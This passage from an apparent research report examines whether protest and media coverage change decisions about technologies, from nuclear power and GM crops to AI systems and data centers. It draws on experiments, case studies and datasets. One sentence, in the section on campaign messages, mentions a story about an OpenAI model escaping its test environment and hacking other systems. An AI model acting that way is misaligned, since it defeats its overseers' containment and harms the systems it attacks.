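The midpoints of these ranges average about 24 points, but a typical protest would probably achieve much less. Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have mattered. He left out the American supersonic airliner, partly because he thought costs and technical problems may have mattered more. He also left out Operation Popeye, in which the American military tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. It ended two days after a journalist exposed it, and Harrison found no record of large protests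 against it. Leaving out cases like these raises the average.

The four lowest estimates all concern nuclear weapons or international agreements, which fits Giugni's view that foreign and defense policy are harder to change. The estimate for Reagan's move toward a freeze is an exception, but it looks too high because his zero option came before the campaign peaked.

The size of an estimate also depends on the outcome chosen. In 1989 a protest movement in Kazakhstan forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for that year, and the test site closed two years later. Protest had a much larger influence on those tests than on Kazakhstan's later decision to give up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, which is the decision Harrison's 5 to 15 points refer to. American money and diplomacy played a large part in that decision.

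## Media coverage and framing: content studies and experiments

Giugni ran six tests of whether protest changed public opinion and opinion then changed policy, and found no such effect in any of them. For protest to work this way, news coverage has to change what people think, and what people think has to change what a government or company does. Researchers know a good deal about the first step, because they can count news reports, read polls and run experiments. They know much less about the second.

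### Competing descriptions of nuclear power

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), William Gamson and Andre Modigliani followed American coverage from 1945 into the 1980s. They classified television news, newsmagazine articles, cartoons and opinion columns by "package", meaning a central idea and its images and catchphrases. The progress package presents nuclear power as the next step in economic growth and its opponents as afraid of change. The runaway package presents it as something people have built and can no longer control. The public accountability package is about companies and officials who promote reactors and answer to nobody.

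Until about 1970 journalists used little besides the progress package. When some of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, the press barely covered it. By the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the antinuclear movement had spent years offering journalists other ways to describe nuclear power. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* reports that public accountability and runaway technology became the main interpretations of the accident, and that *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare." Three Mile Island was more newsworthy, since more than 100,000 people left their homes around it and nobody had to leave Detroit, but journalists in 1979 also had a ready way to describe what had happened.

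Gamson and Modigliani took their opinion data from existing national polls and did not claim that the coverage had caused the results. They thought that people combine what they see in the news with their own experience and conversations. Their packages still help explain some puzzling poll results. Support for nuclear power was already falling before Three Mile Island, and it partly recovered once the publicity died down. Someone who has absorbed both the progress and the runaway packages can favor nuclear power in general and still not want a reactor nearby.

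The dominant description of a technology can also change. Big Think dates the start of a more favorable turn for nuclear power to 2001, under President George W. Bush. Ainsworth (2026) describes how people began to present it less as a catastrophic risk and more as a necessary part of cutting carbon emissions.

### The amount of coverage or its tone

The sociologist Allan Mazur argued in 1981 that opposition to a disputed technology rises when the press reports on it more, even if the reports are balanced, and falls when reporting declines. Readers who keep seeing a technology in the news may conclude that something is wrong with it. Mazur compared the number of articles with the results of repeated national polls. After Three Mile Island, opposition to new nuclear plants jumped, then fell back within months as the number of reports dropped.

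Harrison reviewed the research on GM crops and concluded that the tone of coverage probably mattered more than the amount, which probably had no effect on its own. Newspapers that stressed the risks and played down the benefits made their readers more opposed. Lynn Frewer, Susan Miles and Roy Marsh (2002), in *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, found support for both views. They surveyed people in Britain before, during and after the burst of coverage in the spring of 1999. Perceived risk rose and fell with the reporting, as Mazur would have expected, but a year later people still saw fewer benefits in GM food than they had before.

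It is hard to settle whether the amount or the tone of coverage matters more, because an accident or scandal produces more news and worse news at the same time. The two explanations predict different results only when coverage is heavy and friendly. AI was close to such a case for some years. By Harrison's figures, about 39% of news articles on AI before 2020 stressed everyday benefits and about 5% warned of an apocalypse. Coverage then grew quickly, especially after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the polls had hardly moved when he wrote in 2023, which favors tone over amount as the explanation.

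Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tracked internet searches for "AI regulation". Searches stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People may search for a subject without opposing it, but the timing suggests that reports of identifiable victims drew more attention than years of general warnings.

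France is a difficult case for Mazur's argument. The 2011 Fukushima accident got enormous coverage there, but opposition to nuclear power did not rise for long. In *A Campaign Effect*, Brouard, Gougou and colleagues (2013) found that it declined in 2011–2012 and linked the decline to the presidential election campaign. Once parties take sides on a technology, voters may follow their party more than the news. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI is not yet strongly polarizing in the advanced democracies, so coverage may still have more influence on opinion about it.

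### From opinion to decisions

Cohen and Lichter's *Nuclear Power* (1983) argued that activists, concerned citizens and above all the mass media had come to "call the shots" on reactors, which most experts still supported. It noted that utilities had ordered no new plants since Three Mile Island, but orders had stopped before the accident. Public opposition may matter more to a revival than it did to that halt. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) ranks it among the most salient obstacles to building new reactors in the United States.

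GM crops fit the idea better, since opposition rose in most of the countries that later blocked approvals. But with the neutron bomb, press coverage affected American politicians before it persuaded most of the public. Officials often act on what they expect voters to think, so a campaign can affect a decision before it changes the polls.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected news coverage and votes. Nonviolent protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked them, led newspapers and members of Congress to talk about civil rights. Counties near these protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 points more of the vote. Violence by protesters moved the discussion toward crime and order. Wasow estimated that it shifted white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points in 1968, probably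 enough to decide the election. He based that estimate on rainfall, which keeps people off the streets whatever their politics and so works somewhat like random assignment. Wasow studied elections rather than decisions about a particular technology, but politicians care about election results.

### Experiments on protest tactics

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested how people react to protests they find harmful or highly disruptive. It reports six experiments, three of them preregistered (with plans published in advance), and Psyciencia gives the total sample as 3,399. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the participants were Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about activists for causes such as animal rights or opposition to abortion, who either protested peacefully or did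 things like block a highway or vandalize property.

Extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and in five they also reduced support for its central cause. Participants saw the actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the activists and identified with them less. Even people who agreed with the cause reacted this way. For example, conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less after reading that the activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Activists do not seem to expect this. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot study of 121 activists in which all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they believed it would win public support.

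One group's tactics can change how people see other groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about two organizations in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first organization had radical or moderate aims and whether it used radical or moderate tactics. The second organization was always moderate and was described the same way to every participant.

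| What participants rated | When the first group used moderate tactics | When it used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group, animal rights (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate second group, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate second group, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate second group, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

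The moderate group gained support because it looked more reasonable by comparison. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly only about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

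Radical aims did not help the moderates in the same way, although they reduced support for the group that held them by about twice as much as radical tactics did (1.93 points against 0.95 in the animal rights experiment). Many real groups are radical in both respects. When the first group was radical in both, support for the second, moderate group was 0.27 points higher on the 7-point scale and 4.4 points higher on the 100-point scale than when the first group was moderate in both. This increase was about as large as the overall effect of radical tactics.

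Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favored this result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to see, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were really the same, as opponents often do in politics. The experiments also compared a radical second group with a moderate one, but never tested having no second group. Radical tactics helped an organization, which is different from winning support for a ban. They changed neither support for climate policy nor people's plans to eat less meat.

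The 2020 and 2022 experiments therefore gave conflicting results on whether extreme protest damages the cause itself. Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* describes two later studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme climate protests hurt the activists' standing in both studies, but there was no evidence that they reduced support for climate action. However, an effect of 0.14 standard deviations could easily go undetected with 511 people in two groups.

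Evidence from outside the laboratory is also reassuring for disruptive protesters, but imprecise. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after road and oil-terminal blockades in the spring of 2022. Support for climate policies did not fall. However, samples of this size could miss a real change of about three points, and the surveys had no comparison group of people who had heard nothing about the protests.

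Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, has a different objection. In the experiments everyone reads about the protest, while in reality a blockade gets much more coverage than a peaceful march. The total effect depends on both numbers:

total effect = people reached × average effect on each person

If a march reaches 1 million people and wins over 2% of them, it gains 20,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches 10 million and wins over only 0.5% gains 50,000. But if the blockade on balance puts off 0.5% of the people it reaches, the movement loses 50,000 supporters, and wider coverage increases the loss. An experiment that compares extreme protest only with moderate protest cannot show whether extreme protest is better or worse than none. Extra coverage may still make people see the issue as more important, even if they dislike the protesters.

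### Which messages about AI work

Much of the recent research on how to talk about AI risk comes from organizations that want stricter rules, so it has tended to focus on what would mobilize people. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and human extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs came first overall, children second and extinction last. Inequality also did badly, although it appealed more to people aged 25 to 34.

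This method produces a ranking. In its simplest version, a message's score is:

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so when each message appears equally often, the 18 scores add up to zero. Some messages must therefore have negative scores even if all 18 would make people more likely to act. The test had no control group that read no messages, so it couldn't measure how much any message raised support for regulation.

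Trippenbach and colleagues explain extinction's poor results psychologically. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. One objection is that millions of Europeans signed petitions and marched against the Euromissiles because they feared nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* replies that people in 1983 still remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This explains why nuclear war felt closer than an AI catastrophe does, but not why people were then willing to think about their own deaths.

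Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about one kind of AI harm and then answered questions about their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some of the results. On an index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes the original plan for experiments with eight conditions each.

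The British and American results agree about extinction. Their results on jobs are compatible, because the American test had no environmental message that could have outperformed jobs. The petition is the better measure because signing is an act, though a small one. But the overall signing rate does not show the messages' effect. If a quarter of people would have signed without reading anything, the messages had no effect on signing.

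Some experiments come closer to measuring support for restrictions. Harrison cites research by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, which found that reading media coverage of extinction risk increased support for a pause in AI development. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about catastrophic risk raised the perceived danger most and most clearly affected support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation most, partly by making people think regulation could work. But the participants were divided among a comparison group and three message groups. If the groups were equal, each had 300 people, and a difference of less than about 8 points between two of them on a yes-or-no question could be chance.

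So extinction messages can change opinion even though they are a poor way to persuade people to act. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harm that AI systems do now and help companies advertise their products as powerful. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) had already tested the first claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems. The experiments did not test whether the warnings take up newspaper space or legislators' time that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

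People who choose to attend a talk can change their views a good deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and debate at Harvard about whether advanced AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates least. But people who attend such an event are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. The study also had no comparison group, and the second survey came right after the event.

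Other tests suggest that campaigners need not choose a single theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial as they listened. Conservatives and liberals both responded well to a story that began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then turned to future catastrophe. *UK Compass*, based on a British survey from December 2025, found that the strongest of five policy messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making and what should be done. This is close to Harrison's view that injustice makes a better frame than risk. But the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends talking less about corporate interests and inevitable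 harm, and more about how better design could reduce bias. Focus groups and dial tests show which messages people like, and these may not be the ones that change their minds.

Poll wording can matter as much as a campaign message. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for government oversight of AI among 1,007 likely American voters ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question described that oversight. Part of the gap probably reflects differences between the policies themselves, because the 59% was for national-security testing of the most capable models.

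It is also unclear whether the most popular themes would produce support for the restrictions that campaigners want. Someone who worries about jobs may ask for retraining, and a parent may ask for age limits on chatbots. Neither measure would stop a company from training a more powerful model. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that concern about everyday harms would make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for wider rules. The spread of distrust from mad cow disease to GM crops partly supports this, but Character.AI responded to worries about children with only a narrow change to its service.

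### How long the effects last, and on whom

Most of these experiments asked people what they thought minutes after they had read something, and there is good reason to doubt that such effects last. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Contact long before election day often changed people's answers at first, but the change had faded by the time they voted. Contact close to the election had an average effect of about zero.

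Repeated persuasion does not necessarily change people's views. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), two months of covert persuasion by AI did little to change people's politics. Attitudes to AI regulation may be easier to change than these studies suggest, because few people have held a firm view on it for long. For the same reason, they may also be easier to change back, and the companies that oppose restrictions can pay for their own messages.

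Participants in online experiments also lose nothing by supporting a restriction. They can support a pause in AI development without giving up a chatbot, a job or a data center's tax payments. Almost none of these experiments included the ministers or executives who make such decisions and have to weigh those losses.

*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) is an exception. Wouters and Walgrave showed elected Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration and varied the protesters' numbers, unity, commitment and apparent respectability. Numbers and unity had the most effect on the politicians' views of the issue and their readiness to act on it. But these politicians were also answering a questionnaire straight after watching a report, without facing budget limits or objections from party leaders or companies.

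## Forty-three disputes over deployed AI systems

An organization that withdraws an AI system usually loses money, customers or a way of getting work done, unlike the participants in an experiment. Pi and colleagues examined how companies and public bodies responded to demands that they change or stop such systems. They studied 43 cases, including disputes over school grades, police databases and one planned data center. By their coding, the organization gave up the system or project in 16 cases, though sometimes only in one place.

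### Choosing and coding the cases

Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, for words such as "protest," "petition," "lawsuit" and "strike," and got 296 results. They also drew on the 40 cases collected in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), the 48 examined closely in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), and news coverage. Screening and removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organization, which ruled out manifestos and general complaints online.

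One researcher coded all 43 cases, and two others each coded half of them again. They disagreed about 12, usually because the second coder had found a source the first had missed, and they discussed these until they agreed. They had decided in advance to record who objected, to what, in what way and with what result. While reading the cases, they then identified five factors that seemed to affect the result, so the same 43 cases can't also be used to test those factors.

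| Factor | When it helps the challengers |
|---|---|
| Traceable harm | They can show a concrete harm and link it to a decision by a particular organization |
| Coalition and visibility | Several groups work together and the press reports on them |
| The institution's costs and alternatives | Giving in is cheap, and another way of doing the job is available |
| Enforcement | A court or regulator can make the organization comply |
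| Framing | They connect single incidents to a wider pattern, or describe the problem in a way that a court will consider |

The study also sorts outcomes into four kinds: relief for individuals, such as a refund or a corrected grade; repair or withdrawal of the system; changes to wider rules or practices; and little or no change. A dispute can have several of these, in any order. For example, Character.AI restricted chats for minors before a court had decided any of the families' lawsuits.

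Thirteen disputes ended in the year they began, but three of them achieved nothing beyond publicity. One of the three was a hunger strike in 2025 by an activist who wanted the AI company Anthropic to pause its work. The press covered him for 30 days without reporting any reply from the company.

### Quick reversals

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had advised holding the exams with students spaced apart, but Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told Ofqual to calculate grades instead. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the estimates, partly by using each school's past results, to keep national results close to those of earlier years. Without the adjustment, A-level results would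 have been 12 percentage points better than in 2019, according to AOL's *Timeline* (2020).

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, later told MPs that the fundamental mistake had been to think the public would ever accept grades set by a model. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), he gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do badly on the day and get a B. The model in effect chose those 200 without an exam. All 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A students, and the 200 who got a B could blame the model, where in another year they would have blamed a bad day.

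On 13 August students learned that 39.1% of the grades, about 280,000, were lower than their teachers' estimates. On 15 August Williamson said there would be "no U-turn." On 17 August he announced that students would get the grades their teachers had estimated.

Ofqual could switch to teachers' grades within days because schools had already submitted them. Scotland had also set a precedent on 11 August, when its government went back to teachers' estimates after the exam authority had lowered 124,564 results. Hours later, Williamson tried to avoid the same retreat by letting English students appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual doubted this would produce valid grades but published rules for the appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock and suspended the rules. By then the board expected the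 appeals to give 85% to 90% of candidates their teacher's grade anyway, and thought using teachers' grades for everyone was probably the only way out.

Hundreds of students protested in central London the next day, too late to have much effect on the board's thinking. The earlier outcry mattered more, because it had made the Scottish government retreat and pushed Williamson into offering appeals that his own regulator thought unworkable. Others bore much of the burden of the reversal. More students now qualified for their chosen universities, so the government decided to lift its cap on student numbers, according to the UK Government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*. Results rose further because students could keep a calculated grade that was higher than their teacher's estimate, as Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*.

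The design of Ofqual's model probably mattered little, because England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and all four went back to the teachers' grades, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. When the government cancelled exams again in January 2021, Williamson promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms." The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a similar backlash.

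Three other organizations gave in just as quickly. In December 2020 Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, used an algorithm to decide which staff should get the first Covid-19 vaccines. The algorithm assigned seven of the first 5,000 doses to residents, the junior doctors treating patients. The residents protested, and within days Stanford apologized and had people allocate the doses instead. In May 2023 the American National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa. Users found that it gave weight-loss tips. A NEDA vice president accused one user of lying but withdrew the accusation after an outcry, and NEDA suspended Tessa in June. The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee-Luda in January 2021, after people complained that the chatbot produced hate speech and that the company had used personal data from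 a dating app without consent.

Pi and colleagues attribute all four reversals to harms that were immediate and easy to trace, together with cheap alternatives and heavy publicity. But it is less clear that NEDA had a cheap alternative, since it had just dismissed the people who could have replaced its chatbot, Tessa. Johnson and colleagues offer a better explanation. They found that organizations abandon stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than systems that other work depends on. NEDA could switch Tessa off without rebuilding anything else. By contrast, Arkansas had to find a new way of assessing patients when courts struck down the algorithm that set its home-care hours.

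### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

Google's employees have protested against two government contracts, with opposite results. Both times, their main objection was that Google's technology would help an army.

| | Project Maven | Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | US Defense Department | Israeli government |
| Work | AI tools to analyze drone footage | Cloud computing, in a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon |
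| Contract | Signed in September 2017, due to expire in March 2019 | Signed in 2021; does not allow the companies to stop service because of a boycott |
| Protest | More than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations within months | Hundreds of workers signing letters and demonstrating over several years |
| Result | Google let the contract expire | Google kept the contract |

Maven became public knowledge in March 2018. Employees wrote in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Castelino 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Executives replied that the tools were for non-offensive tasks and would save lives (Firstpost, *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*). On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google then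 published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

The protest very probably changed Google's decision. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes Maven as part of Greene's major effort to sell cloud services to the government, so Google had a strong reason to renew. Giving in also put other business at risk. Greene said that Google would not pursue similar contracts, according to a staff email quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). But the Pentagon was little affected, since it continued Maven with other contractors.

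The clearest difference between the two disputes is what Google had to do to satisfy its employees. It could finish the promised work on Maven and decline to sign again, but to leave Nimbus it would have had to break a contract that specifically covers boycott pressure. Britain's treaty with France had similarly tied it to Concorde. The Nimbus clause also suggests that the Israeli government foresaw a campaign like the one against Maven and protected itself before the protests began.

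Contract terms may not be the whole explanation. The Nimbus protest was smaller than the Maven protest, and it could not set a deadline because no renewal was due. Nolan (May 2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google had made a new AI agreement with the Pentagon and that its employees' leverage appeared limited. If the employees had failed only because of the Nimbus clause, they should have had as much influence over this new contract as they had over Maven, since Google was free to refuse it. That they apparently did not suggests that Google now values military work more, or fears losing staff less, than it did in 2018.

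### Disputes that changed little

In São Paulo, consumer groups went to court in 2022 to stop the metro from using facial recognition. A judge suspended the system, but another court overturned the suspension that October because Brazil's data protection law exempts public security. The harms, such as false matches, were mostly potential, while the authorities had already spent money on the system and could cite passenger safety.

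Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service from images it collected online. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of €95.7 million. It has largely avoided paying, because it has no office or assets in the European Union and says European law does not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company's executives, a way to pursue individuals when the company itself is out of reach.

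Canada had more success with Clearview, without a fine. Its privacy commissioners began investigating in early 2020, and in July the company said it would stop offering its service in the country and suspended its contract with the federal police. Clearview lost little by leaving one market, whereas the European authorities were asking for €95.7 million from a company that said it had no customers there.

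Pi and colleagues compare the European fines with a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. Both disputes involved well-documented harm and active coalitions, but in the authors' case a court could enforce its decisions. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train AI on books it had bought, but that its use of pirated copies was not fair use. With a trial approaching, the company agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 500,000 books. The authors won compensation and a change in how Anthropic obtains its data, but they did not stop it from training on books it had bought.

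In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter did not lead to a pause, which Pi and colleagues attribute to the harms not having happened yet and to the demand going against the commercial direction of the whole industry. The letter also addressed many companies at once, and any company that stopped alone would have given its rivals six months to catch up or pull ahead.

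The letter prompted discussion of regulation and safety audits during 2023, but Pi and colleagues code its outcome as symbolic or none and treat the dispute as having ended that year. This is fair for a demand for a six-month pause, but an assessment after one year can't capture slow effects like those of the Swiss campaign at Kaiseraugst, which took fifteen years to contribute to a nuclear moratorium.

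### When one strength makes up for a weakness

Pi and colleagues claim that a surplus of one of the five factors cannot offset a lack of another. If they are right, a famous campaign with no way to enforce its demands should fail even if it gains more supporters.

Their main example is a dispute over Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, in Idaho. The state cut disabled people's care budgets and refused to explain the formula it used, calling it a trade secret. The people affected sued in 2012, arguing that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts, which they could argue without seeing the formula. In 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula. By then, according to Johnson and colleagues, the plaintiffs' lawyers had spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts. The state then delayed the change, and in March 2025 a court held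 it in contempt and appointed an official to supervise the work. The plaintiffs had clear harm, allies and a good legal argument, but these did not make up for weak enforcement after the settlement.

Project Maven does not fit the claim so well, because support made up for the lack of traceable harm. The employees who signed the letter had suffered no harm from the contract, and no court or regulator could have made Google drop it. They had almost nothing on two of the five factors, but they won within three months because they were numerous, well publicized and hard to replace.

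Deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI) are a second exception. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. A single known organization had both built and used the system in about 45% of all the incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 for which the database recorded a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes.

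This does little to contradict the idea that traceable harm helps, because the database's label is misleading. Editors were supposed to record official statements from the organization responsible, but 97% of the recorded responses were something else, such as reactions from parents, police or legislators. The finding therefore shows that anonymous harm can mobilize other people, but it is weak evidence about whether companies answer for harm that is clearly theirs. In October 2023, for example, parents at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of female students had circulated among pupils. The police had no images, so they had no easy way to find whoever had made them. The families campaigned for new laws instead, and in 2025 New Jersey made harmful deepfakes a crime and Congress passed the Take It Down Act.

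A weaker version of the claim fits the cases better. Challengers need either an opponent that loses little by giving in or somebody with the power to force it. Google could give up Maven with little loss, and NEDA could do the same with its chatbot. A court could force Anthropic to pay. Nobody could force Clearview to pay its European fines. The companies that received the pause letter could not give in without significant loss, and nobody ordered them to. This rule resembles Luders's argument about what targets lose by holding out or giving in, and is just as easy to fit to a known result.

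### Systems that return

An organization can withdraw a system without the technology disappearing. PredPol sold American police departments software that predicted where crime would occur. Palo Alto and Los Angeles both dropped it. Johnson and colleagues report that a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and public records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of cities. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the software.

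Vendors often have little reason to stop supplying a faulty system, because their customers pay for the failure. The Arkansas home-care algorithm came from an outside organization, interRAI, but the state paid the whole $460,000 settlement to three patients. Arkansas replaced the algorithm with another assessment tool in 2019, but the litigation continued until the 2023 settlement.

A ban can also weaken. In May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop city agencies from using facial recognition, after 26 local organizations campaigned for the ban. In March 2024 the city's voters approved a measure that lets the police use new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval. A lawsuit that year alleged that the police had already been getting around the ban.

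Other withdrawals were narrow from the start. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) notes that Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued running them in Pittsburgh, and that the hiring company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the rest. Scatter Lab released a new version of Lee-Luda in 2022.

Johnson and colleagues also found that every relevant law or policy in their 40 cases banned only the use of an algorithm, not its development. A company could therefore lose all of these disputes and still be free to improve the technology and sell it elsewhere.

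### How often organizations withdraw a system

None of these studies gives a success rate for people who contest AI. Chappidi and Singh come closest to a base rate. They searched another public collection of AI controversies, the AIAAIC Repository, for entries in which the organization had suspended, scrapped or withdrawn something. They then removed cases that did not involve AI or in which the system had come back. The share of withdrawn systems is very different in each collection:

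| Collection | Cases | Withdrawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Pi and colleagues | 43 | 16 | 37% |
| Chappidi and Singh | 2,109 | 91 | 4% |

The differences come mostly from how the researchers chose and counted their cases. Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns to abandon an algorithm, picked well-documented ones, and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. Pi and colleagues included disputes in which people wanted money or an apology, and picked cases for variety, so a common type of dispute might appear only once. The 2,109 entries include many scams and errors after which nobody asked for a withdrawal.

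Public cases may also exaggerate how often outside criticism ends AI projects. Of the 91 withdrawals, 77 came after the system was in use, and criticism from the public, experts or other affected people played a part in about half. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems about projects their organizations had abandoned or, in their view, should have abandoned. Of the 17 projects the respondents described, 14 had problems with data, design or performance, and only 3 raised ethical concerns. Most of the abandoned projects ended before anyone outside the organization could have protested. The sample is small and the respondents were volunteers, but the answers suggest that organizations often drop AI systems because they don't work well enough or cost too much.

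## Local opposition to AI data centers

Data centers house the computers that train and run AI systems. People who object to a data center can often go to their town council, while people who object to an AI system usually have to persuade the organization that runs it. Opponents of data centers have organized in nearly every American state, which makes their opposition the largest current test of whether backlash can affect AI's physical infrastructure.

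### What the totals measure

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It tracks political risks to data center projects and sells its detailed reports.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | $64 billion (16 projects) | 142 |
| All of 2025 | At least $156 billion | 396 |
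| January–March 2026 | About $130 billion (at least 75 projects) | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | $68 billion (45 projects) | 843 |

The first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists every project in its total. Opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed $46 billion. A project counts as blocked if officials refused a permit or the developer withdrew because of opposition, and as delayed if the timetable slipped but the developer was still seeking approval. One "delayed" project, in Santa Clara, California, won approval after five months.

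Data Center Watch counts a withdrawn plan as blocked even if the developer proposes a similar one nearby, which it lists as a separate entry. Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area that August. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan in Virginia and later proposed a smaller building on the same site. The other blocked projects were worth about $3.3 billion, or 5% of the headline figure. Data Center Watch warns that utilities, infrastructure and the market also cause delays.

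Narrower counts still show rapid growth. The Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites a tally by the news site Heatmap, which counted two projects cancelled because of local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The most recent figures, from the climate company Relae, show that community opposition stopped 16 projects between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in that quarter.

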